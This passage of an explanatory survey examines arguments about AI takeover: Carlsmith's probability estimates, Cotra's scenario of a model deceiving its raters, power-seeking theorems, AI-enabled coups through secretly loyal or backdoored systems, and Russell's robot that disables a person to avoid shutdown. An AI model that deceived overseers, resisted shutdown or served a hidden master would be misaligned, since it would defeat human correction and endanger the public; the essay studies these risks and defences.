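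The example also shows how the reasoning can fail. The goal of counting "as accurately as possible" has no natural end, but a system that had to deliver one reasonable estimate by Friday would gain nothing from running until September. A system that also cared about honesty and the director's wishes might reject manipulation even if it improved the count, or might never consider it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) describes a system that does harm by wrongly sending electricity to only one of two towns, but doesn't try to stop engineers from correcting it.

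Carlsmith thinks training might produce systems that don't look for ways to gain power, and says this would be great news. But such a system would have to keep overlooking useful plans it was capable of finding. He regards power-seeking as the most likely route from a misaligned system to an existential catastrophe, because it makes mistakes hard to correct. Contamination from a nuclear accident is also difficult to clean up, but a power-seeking system could plan against the people trying to correct it.

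### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true. The premises concern systems that make plans, understand how power would help those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion.

| Premise | Probability | A main reason for doubt |
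|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | AI may progress more slowly |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised tools may do the same work |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training may remove the tendency, or tests may reveal it |
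| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may prompt people to act first |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may still contain it |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The machines might create a good future |

To get the probability that all six are true, he multiplies them:

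0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The result is about 5%, but it moves a good deal when someone changes a single premise.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 rises from 65% to 100% | 7.9% |
| Premise 3 rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Premise 3 falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
| Premise 6 falls from 95% to 50% | 2.7% |

Someone who thinks AI companies have already shown the first two premises to be true can set both to 100% and get an overall estimate of 9.9%, without becoming more pessimistic about alignment. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high figures for all the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

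Yudkowsky has objected to this way of estimating risk, which he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People rarely give any premise a probability near 100%, so they can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument into enough steps. Six premises at 90% each multiply to only 53%. Carlsmith accepts that this is a danger of his method but points out that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also notes that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false, which would make his figure too low.

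The final number therefore deserves little weight. The separate estimates are more useful, because by comparing them, two people who disagree about the total can find out whether they disagree about the technology, the companies or the world's ability to respond.

### How training could produce the wrong goal

Somebody gave Bostrom's paperclip machine its goal, but developers of modern AI systems don't write goals into them this way. A system that improves by trial and error against a score may come to pursue a goal that nobody chose directly.

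Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, described how this could lead to a takeover in "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover" (2022). She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex to do a wide range of work on a computer. People rate the results, and training makes Alex better at earning high ratings.

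To do the work, Alex has to understand the world, including its own training and the people who rate it. Those people make mistakes, so Alex sometimes earns a higher rating by hiding a fault than by admitting it. If the raters catch a deception and punish it, Alex may learn to be honest, or it may learn to deceive only when they won't notice. It gets the same ratings either way. Cotra calls the second behaviour "playing the training game".

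The counting system could learn in the same way. Suppose the museum's staff check its counts against photographs. In fog they can't see the birds either, and they prefer a confident figure to an admission that the picture is unclear. A system whose goal is to be accurate and one whose goal is to look accurate would score equally well on clear days. In fog, the system whose goal is to look accurate would score better, because it would give the confident figure the staff prefer.

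In Cotra's story, the company later uses many copies of Alex for its own research, and people understand less and less of what the copies do. As long as the raters are in charge, a system that wants high ratings behaves well. Once it could take control of the ratings, or of the computers that record them, it would have less reason to please anyone. Cotra assumes the company is racing its rivals and takes only fairly basic precautions, which is why her title includes the phrase "without specific countermeasures".

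Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann made a related case in "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" (2022). They distinguish flawed rewards from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the rewards are right but the system learns the wrong goal, like the agent that ignored the moved coin. In "Instrumental convergence and power-seeking" (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes a simple case in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, the agent collected them and ignored the chests.

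The keys had been useful only as a means, but the agent learned to pursue them anyway. A more capable system might learn to value money, influence or its own survival because these had helped it during training. It would then seek power for its own sake, so limiting its final goal to one estimate by Friday would not help.

These arguments are a good reason not to rely on scores alone. But they don't show how often training produces a system like Alex when it could have produced an honest one, which depends on facts about training that nobody can settle by argument.

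### If anyone builds it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the most pessimistic version of this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and can't read a system's goals from the billions of numbers that make it up. They compare training with evolution, which favoured a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people with that taste invented sweeteners that supply almost none. In the same way, a superintelligence might pursue strange things that are only loosely related to what its makers rewarded. They argue that very few of the futures it might prefer would contain living people, and that it would be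 able to bring about the one it chose.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think developers will get only one attempt at controlling an AI that could take over. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive to learn from a failure here. Methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the first system with that ability, and there is no safe way to test them on it beforehand. The two want governments to agree to halt the development of more advanced AI worldwide.

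Carlsmith's figures imply a risk of only about 10% once such systems are possible and people have strong reasons to build them. Yudkowsky and Soares see a greater risk, partly because they are writing about superintelligence, while Carlsmith's systems need not be superintelligent. Most of the remaining difference is that Carlsmith allows for several points at which people could notice a problem, recall a product or pass a law, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same superior intelligence to defeat all these defences together.

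The comparison with evolution is weaker than it first appears, because developers can test a system, change the training and try again, whereas evolution had no aim to check people's tastes against. Carlsmith makes this point about the popular comparison between people and chimpanzees, since chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Still, testing helps only if it reveals the system's real goals, and a system that plays the training game would try to pass the tests whatever its goals were.

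The claim that people will get only one attempt at making superintelligence safe is strongest if AI ability increases suddenly. If it grows gradually, people will probably see lesser failures first, such as thefts and deceptions, and could learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to think that present methods don't make superintelligence safe, but weaker reasons to be nearly certain that it would kill everyone.

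### Would a machine pursue power because it is useful?

Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but denies that we can infer from this what an AI system would do. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim, that many kinds of system would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

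Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. The best-known attempt is "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. Its power in a state *s* is

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the present state, and *V*\* is the total reward the agent can collect from there if it acts as well as possible. *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Roughly, an agent is powerful when it could do well whatever its goal was.

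Suppose an agent can choose one of four permanent situations, one of which is being switched off. Shutdown ranks first in only a quarter of the possible preference orderings, so an agent whose preferences are unknown would probably choose something else. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one choice leads to everything that another does, or to an equivalent set of possibilities and more, it is at least as likely to be the best choice under most ways of shuffling the rewards.

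Thorstad has three main objections. First, Turner and colleagues prove a result about keeping options open, but they only conjecture that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. Second, the proof depends on how the modeller represents shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland. Third, if a sensible agent would treat all those states as one, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

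His last objection is that developers don't choose an AI system's rewards at random, so the behaviour that most ways of shuffling those rewards would favour isn't necessarily likely. Similarly, someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour a crime. That doesn't make a crime likely, because the person's upbringing did not shuffle their values.

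An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, has a similar weakness. They show that an agent will strip resources from any region of the universe it doesn't care about if it can use them elsewhere. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds this unsurprising, since he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. The theorem doesn't explain why designers would build a machine that cares so little about the region where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove that an agent that does care about a region will take its resources if it gains enough elsewhere. That result is more worrying, but whether the agent takes the resources still depends on how much its designers make it care.

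### Tarsney's reply

The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the best reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He drops Turner's assumption that an agent collects rewards as it moves between states. His agents may have any preferences over final outcomes, and they have more power when they can choose from a wider range of outcomes and probabilities. He proves that an agent with randomly chosen preferences is at least as likely to take an option that gives it more power as one that gives it less, and on some definitions more likely.

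But he also proves that no general measure of power can predict such an agent's choice between every pair of options. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of its choice, leaving the others equally likely, or raise the chance of one to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. An agent that likes every outcome but one would rule that one out. An agent that likes only one outcome would raise its chance to a half. No single ranking of the two options by power would predict both choices.

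The difficulty largely disappears when an agent can gain almost complete control. It can then bring about whatever it prefers, so nearly every agent has a strong reason to want that position. Tarsney concludes that convergence may predict little about a system surrounded by equally strong rivals, but more about one with a good chance of winning outright. Such a system would still have to weigh what it could lose by trying against what it could get by cooperating. If he is right, people can learn only so much from watching weaker systems, because those systems don't face the most important choice, which is whether to try to take control.

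Tarsney does not claim to have shown that AI will be dangerous. He also notes that power doesn't always come at other people's expense. In his example, a group of friends is so accommodating that any one of them could choose the pizza for everyone, which means they all have complete power over the choice at the same time. Agents come into conflict when they want different things and won't give way.

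The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical, and finds only modest biases towards keeping one's desires, preserving options and leaving less to chance. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on some of these biases, concedes to him that knowing a bias's direction but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". That seems an accurate description of what the theorems establish. Cotra and Ngo don't need the theorems, because they argue from what training rewards rather than from what most imaginable agents would do.

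### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) object to an earlier step in the argument. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They say that "intelligence" means something different in each premise. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, count Müller and Cannon's paper among the few scholarly attempts to oppose the argument.

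A machine that people could not control would need *general* intelligence, the ability to think about everything people can, including ethics. But the claim that intelligence can be combined with any goal is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine that plays Go. Defenders of the argument expect it to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent or by killing everyone. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that killing everyone is wrong, since a machine able to outwit humanity should be able to ask whether winning at Go is worth it.

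Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could question its goal, but would need some standard for its answer. If it cares only about paperclips, it will judge a change of goal by how many paperclips would result. It would therefore usually keep its goal, but would switch if a stronger machine offered it a huge number of paperclips to do so.

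The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why so intelligent a machine couldn't move beyond this narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so must have had a different goal from the start, something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. This answer is consistent, but it is partly true by definition. People do seem to change what they care about after thinking, and it is unclear whether an advanced AI would resemble them or the paperclip machine. Häggström thinks human flexibility may come from confusion about what we want. He also concedes that his reply has difficulties if objective moral truths exist that could motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind.

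An example from Russell makes this last possibility look doubtful. A program built to lose at chess gets better at losing as it becomes more capable, and doesn't start trying to win.

Bostrom's thesis is hard to assess partly because the word "can" is ambiguous. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, in which almost any goal can go with almost any intelligence in every environment, from a weak one, in which each combination is possible in some environment. The weak version is easier to defend, but we can infer little from it about the systems that companies will actually build. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes that intelligence and values are completely separate. It argues that living things learn what they need to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This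 may be true, but it offers people little comfort unless those values include human welfare, which intelligence does not guarantee, since intelligent people have committed many atrocities.

Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger for language models, because they learn from human writing and pick up a great deal of moral knowledge. Thorstad put Russell's cancer case to GPT-4o and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A system that could take over the world would presumably understand those reasons at least as well. But Cotra's Alex would have given the same answer, because the people rating it would have liked that answer.

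## People seize power with machine armies

A perfectly obedient machine would still be dangerous if its owner wanted to rule. On this view, if machines ever conquer the world, a person or a small group will most likely rule it afterwards. Researchers still disagree about whether machines would want power, but plenty of people have wanted absolute power. The need for many other people's help has usually held them back.

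Tom Davidson doubts that humanity will lose power by gradual drift, but he takes more seriously the danger that people will use AI to seize it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize an established democracy. They don't say how many people would try, or that such a coup is likelier than a rebellion by machines. They think someone might begin with modest ambitions, or come to believe that taking power was the only way to prevent a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 dangers, and the centralisation of power ranked among the five most severe.

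### The people a ruler needs

Mature democracies rarely have even attempted military coups. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The expectation matters because an officer who joins a plot that nobody else joins will probably go to prison. Plotters therefore have to persuade many people at once that they will win. An army can also turn on a government that mistreats the population its soldiers come from, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, or stand aside while someone else overthrows it.

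Soldiers' ability to refuse orders does not reliably prevent coups. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues quote. The rest of the army only had to stay out of the way. Soldiers have also obeyed many terrible orders. Still, a machine army might remove the risk of refusal that every plotter so far has had to worry about.

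### Three routes to a loyal army

Davidson and colleagues are writing about AI well beyond today's. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. They also expect such systems to be numerous. By one estimate, the largest AI company could have enough computers in 2030 for 10²³ operations per second, while estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between

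10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁶ and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10¹⁰ copies,

or from a million to ten billion. The estimate is obviously very rough, but even the low figure would give a plotter a million expert assistants who never talk to journalists.

The simplest route is *singular loyalty*, in which machines openly obey one leader. A president could justify demanding this by citing his formal role as commander-in-chief. Engineers may prefer it too, because it is hard to specify what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. In a war, the government might deploy the machines before anyone had settled that question. Loyal systems in the civil service could also watch opponents and censor the press, so a leader might remove most checks on his power without using the army. He could then replace the allies who had helped him, leaving no faction able to threaten him.

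An AI system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. The executive would first replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, which defence contractors would eventually use to design weapons. The original tampering may have happened several generations of AI before an army inspects the resulting drones.

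This would be hard to do today, because it would take a lot of technical work and some of the people doing it would probably notice what it was for. Banerjee and Aarne agree in *AI Integrity* (2026) that present models lack the intelligence and independence to scheme for a hidden master. But cruder tampering has already happened. They describe a security researcher who, working alone, planted text in public code that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get around the model's safeguards.

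The third route is *exclusive access*, in which one group has far better AI than everyone else. Rising costs may leave only a few companies at the frontier, and a government might merge them. Davidson gives a 40% chance that better software alone will bring as much progress as three recent years in the first four months after AI systems take over AI research. A company with a four-month lead could then be as far ahead of its rivals as ChatGPT was of GPT-2. Its leaders might use that lead to hack an army's machines, or to build weapons in factories with no workers to report them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) extends the argument to systems that companies and governments use internally before release, when outsiders may not know what the systems can do.

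Exclusive access is the most speculative of these, since it depends on very rapid progress and on rivals failing to catch up. A secret arms factory would also need land, electricity and metal, all of which are hard to hide. Singular loyalty requires much less, because an army only has to automate and keep the kind of command structure it already has.

### The Moscow coup with a different army

In August 1991, eight Soviet officials tried to stop President Mikhail Gorbachev from handing more power to the Soviet republics. They confined him to his holiday home in Crimea, claimed he was ill and announced that the vice president had taken over. The group included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so it commanded nearly every armed unit in the country. Tanks entered Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, went to the parliament building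 and called for resistance, and crowds gathered to defend the building.

The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit expected a massacre and refused to take part, and other commanders held their troops back. Some tank crews had already changed sides. The next day the defence minister ordered the army out of Moscow, and the coup collapsed. The plotters had also made mistakes, such as failing to arrest Yeltsin at the start, so these refusals were not the only reason they lost.

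Suppose the assault needed five units, and each had a 70% chance of obeying. If they decided independently, the chance that all five would obey was 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Replacing three of the units with machines that always obeyed would have left only two human decisions and raised the chance to 0.7², or 49%. Replacing all five would have raised it to 100%.

These figures are invented, and real commanders don't decide independently. In Moscow, each hesitated partly because the others did. But the calculation shows that a plotter's chances could improve a great deal long before machines replaced the whole army.

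The outcome would also have depended on whom the machines obeyed.

| The machines obey | Likely result in August 1991 |
|---|---|
| The defence minister | They storm the building, and the coup probably succeeds |
| The president personally | They ignore the plotters, but Gorbachev could use them for a coup of his own |
| The law, as they understand it | They have to judge whether Gorbachev is really ill |
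| Their developer, in secret | The developer picks the winner, or takes power himself |

It can be hard to tell whether an order is lawful. The Soviet constitution allowed the vice president to take over if the president could not do his job, so the plotters had a legal argument, though it rested on a false medical claim. A machine that checked only whether the constitution allowed the transfer of power, and not whether the medical claim was true, might have accepted the argument.

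### Rivalry between states

A coup in the country with the most advanced AI might extend its leaders' power to other countries. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such a country could dominate the others by blocking their AI programmes, by developing weapons that matter even more than nuclear ones, or by growing much faster for long enough. An elected government could do the same. People abroad might see little difference, since they would have no vote in either case. For roughly this reason, Cade expected machine-led rivalry to end in a single world dictatorship.

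In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that in this rivalry between the United States and China, the other side might win the race, the race might start a war, and both sides might lose control of what they build. Some analysts they cite think a superintelligent system could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either would make the enemy's nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent.

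The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. These are serious reasons to doubt that anyone could dominate the world, but they are less reassuring about war, because a government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent might still strike first in a crisis.

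Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether a state would go to war to stop a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so they advise the United States not to provoke China.

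The race also makes a coup at home easier, because a country that centralises AI development to guard against foreign domination could become more exposed to its own leaders. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme for advanced AI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary, because whoever controlled it could build secret loyalties into the AI or keep the best systems for themselves. They concede that such a project might reduce racing between companies, spend more on safety and be harder to steal from.

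### Obedience and rebellion

Engineers who fear that a machine might rebel want it to follow instructions, accept correction and switch off when told to. Someone trying to seize power would want a machine with the same traits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the "alignment tradeoff" in the title of a 2025 paper.

Asimov's Laws rank avoiding harm to humans above obedience. A robot that follows them is not much use to someone trying to seize power, but the same ranking leads the computers in "The Evitable Conflict" to take over humanity's affairs. Anyone who lets a machine refuse orders has to trust its judgement about when to refuse.

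*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI can allow the kind of human disobedience that helped to prevent nuclear war. One compromise is a machine that may decline to act but never resists being switched off or corrected. The Alpha officers behaved much like this when they stayed out of the assault but did not fight the plotters. That was enough because the plotters had nobody better to send. The compromise fails if a usurper can retrain the machines overnight and give the order again, so he would have to be kept away from the training as well as the weapons.

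The two dangers can also occur together. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who attempts such a coup probably makes it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because he has to trust the machines and can't easily use people to monitor them. Davidson and colleagues accept that a coup of this kind might succeed only until the machines turned on the new ruler. The commenter adds that if the machines did hand over the country as instructed, this would be some evidence that alignment was working.

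### Refusal, shared control and audits

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup. The Moscow plotters' medical claim shows how such a rule could fail, and a leader with a superhuman legal adviser could search for much better loopholes. A committee could rule on doubtful cases, but if the machines always deferred to it, the committee could stage a coup itself. Armies may also not want systems that can refuse orders, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

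It might work better to bar autonomous weapons from ever firing on their own country's citizens, a cruder rule that Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any uprising at home, which would restore the old check where it matters most. Machines would also need less legal judgement to follow this rule. A leader could still try to get around it by describing his opponents as foreign invaders, so the machines would need some way to tell citizens from invaders.

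Control could also be divided. Separate officers might each command a small group of machines, or a large group of machines might act only when several people approve, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. In 1991 the heads of the army, the police and the KGB were all in the plot, so this would have helped only if approval had also been needed from someone outside it. Dividing control would also slow an army down, and generals who already worry about losing seconds to an enemy would resist that.

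If a government bought its machines from several suppliers, no single disloyal supplier could provide enough force for a coup. But if all the suppliers used the same AI system to design their products, a hidden loyalty in that system might spread to all the machines. Davidson and colleagues also propose a remote off switch that doesn't depend on the machine's own judgement. This would help against both a rebellion and a coup, unless the plotters seized the switch and used it on the forces defending the government.

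Audits for hidden loyalties are at an early stage. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only question a model rarely detected a narrow loyalty that the researchers had planted, even when the auditors knew whom it served. Checks on the training data did better. This supports Davidson and colleagues' demand that auditors see a model's inner workings and training data as well as its answers. But a company might refuse, or its systems might be so far ahead of the auditors' own that full access would not help.

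Banerjee and Aarne would combine audits with secure computers, checks on training data and constant monitoring of systems in use. They consider all four underdeveloped and warn that it may never be possible to be certain that a system is loyal. Monitoring may still catch a disloyal system that passed every test, but it is less useful against a president or chief executive who can dismiss the people doing the monitoring.

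A leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these safeguards, so Davidson and colleagues want them in place before AI systems can help much with a coup. They argue that even powerful people should support this now, because none of them can be sure who will end up able to take over. The argument is good while the outcome is uncertain, but it will be much less persuasive to a government or company that is confident of winning.

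## Takeover is science fiction or a distraction

Few sceptics think AI is harmless. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador accept that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war. They expect people to command those armies, and reject only the idea that a machine would try to rule of its own accord. LeCun is probably the most prominent scientist who holds this view. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on the methods behind modern AI.

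### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker said that people who fear a takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, a remark quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Shermer, 2017). He developed the point in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), part of which appeared in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He compares the fear of takeover to worrying that jets, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and carry off our cattle. Evolution gave people both intelligence and a desire to beat rivals and hoard resources, but in his view a designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that happily barbecue themselves for people to eat.

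LeCun and Zador add evidence from animals. Orangutans are very intelligent but mostly live alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy. Male elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. They conclude that the urge to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence.

This is a good answer to stories about resentful robots. But Bostrom also separates intelligence from goals, so Pinker's opponents share his premise. They disagree with him about whether a machine with no wish for power would still find power useful. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun, argues that even animals usually seek dominance as a means to something else, such as food or mates, a description that fits the male elephants well.

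Pinker answers stories in which a machine turns everyone into paperclips with a separate argument. A system that pursued one goal and ignored all others would be "artificially stupid", he writes in a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*. He argues that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so a brilliant machine would not take such a request literally. He has turned out to be partly right, because language models interpret requests far more sensibly than the genies of folklore. But this answer fits badly with his first argument, because if goals are separate from intelligence, a machine could understand exactly what people wanted and still pursue something else.

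### The coffee robot

After the 2019 article appeared, LeCun and Zador debated it online with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. A transcript survives as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and nothing else counts. On the way, a person might switch the robot off, with probability *p*, but the robot can first press a button that disables the person. Its expected rewards are:

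- 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone
- 1 if it presses the button

It does better by pressing the button even if *p* is one in a million, although nobody gave it hatred, ambition or an instinct to survive.

LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguards, as they would be to build cars without brakes. In the example, a penalty *c* for pressing the button reduces the reward to 1 − *c*, so the robot leaves the person alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. Zador pointed out that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. If the attack fails with probability *r* and the robot then loses the coffee, its expected reward from attacking is 1 − *r*, so it attacks only when *r* is smaller than *p*.

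Both replies work in the example, but neither is enough outside it. Zador's applies only to machines that would probably lose. LeCun's penalty covers the button, but the designer would also have to anticipate the robot locking the door or sending the person on an errand. Russell doubts that designers can list everything that matters. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks once it saw the problems. Russell took this as evidence for his side, since a capable company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people.

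LeCun's best point is that engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas laws and education only influence people from outside. He would also build specialised machines to police the others. Bengio answered that the automated critics engineers already use in training tend to be biased, so a machine that polices others could have faults of its own. He suspected that the two sides differed mainly over how much risk they could accept. LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of getting the objective right, while Russell would not. A later *review of debate on instrumental convergence* agrees more often with Russell and Bengio but finds the whole exchange confused.

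### Human error

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but this did not worry Yann LeCun. The headline of Forlini (2026) sums up the interview he gave to Fortune that autumn: *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed "leaky sandboxes" (sandboxes are the closed environments in which companies test agents). According to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, he said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them and the sandboxes were horribly designed.

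That may well be correct, but it weakens LeCun's 2019 argument that only very stupid people would leave out the safeguards. By his own account, one of the world's leading AI companies later ran powerful agents without adequate safeguards. Russell's coffee robot was also meant to illustrate how agents can do harm while doing what people asked. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed OpenAI's management too, but Perfil notes that his conclusion, that companies should answer for such incidents, was the opposite of LeCun's.

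In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, LeCun said that almost no current AI agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this might be dangerous. He seems to think the danger is that they are unreliable, not that they might rebel.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a general version of this view, which they call the argument from human frailty. The argument holds that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as carelessness or greed, so people should work on those failings and need not spend much on studying takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every accident counts as a human failing, the claim that AI is dangerous only through human failings is trivially true and gives engineers no guidance. If only some failings matter, somebody has to study takeover to find out which ones would let a machine take over.

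Pinker's advice is not to build an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer. This would work only if developers recognised the dangerous system before they finished it and all of them held back. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. They point out that when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked companies in 2023 to pause for six months, no leading company did. Several executives have since endorsed a slower pace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*.

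### An idea from fiction

LeCun also thinks films have taught people what to fear. Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) reports that he called the fear of extinction "preposterous" and mentioned *The Terminator*. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Los Angeles Times that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He thinks AI companies find them tempting because they help to recruit a certain type of person.

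Some academic writing does resemble science fiction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. A considerable share of the authors described the loss of control in terms of consciousness, sentience or similar inner states, and many assumed that machines would attain them. One expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality, much like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

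The fact that a danger appears in fiction doesn't show whether it is real. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction a year later. Wells also described an invasion from Mars, which is not a real danger. We can distinguish the two because we know some physics and have looked at Mars, not because of anything in the novels.

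An idea's origin does affect how much its popularity counts as evidence. If most people who believe in a takeover do so because they have seen so many films about it, their agreement is poor evidence. Anyone who takes the danger seriously therefore needs to give an argument that doesn't depend on fiction. Russell's coffee robot is one such argument, and critics have to address its reasoning instead of criticizing Skynet.

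Recruitment may help explain why companies talk about extinction, but not why Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, left Google in 2023 so he could discuss the danger freely.

### Materials, institutions and time

Pinker also objects to treating intelligence as an elixir that can solve any problem, and describes it as a collection of gadgets, each suited to particular tasks. He argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, one subject at a time, and that a faster computer does not make an experiment run faster. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that designs a better chip in an instant. To make the chip, the AI would still need a factory, enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world and sealed rooms full of special equipment. Pinker says the AI would be a brain in a vat without human help.

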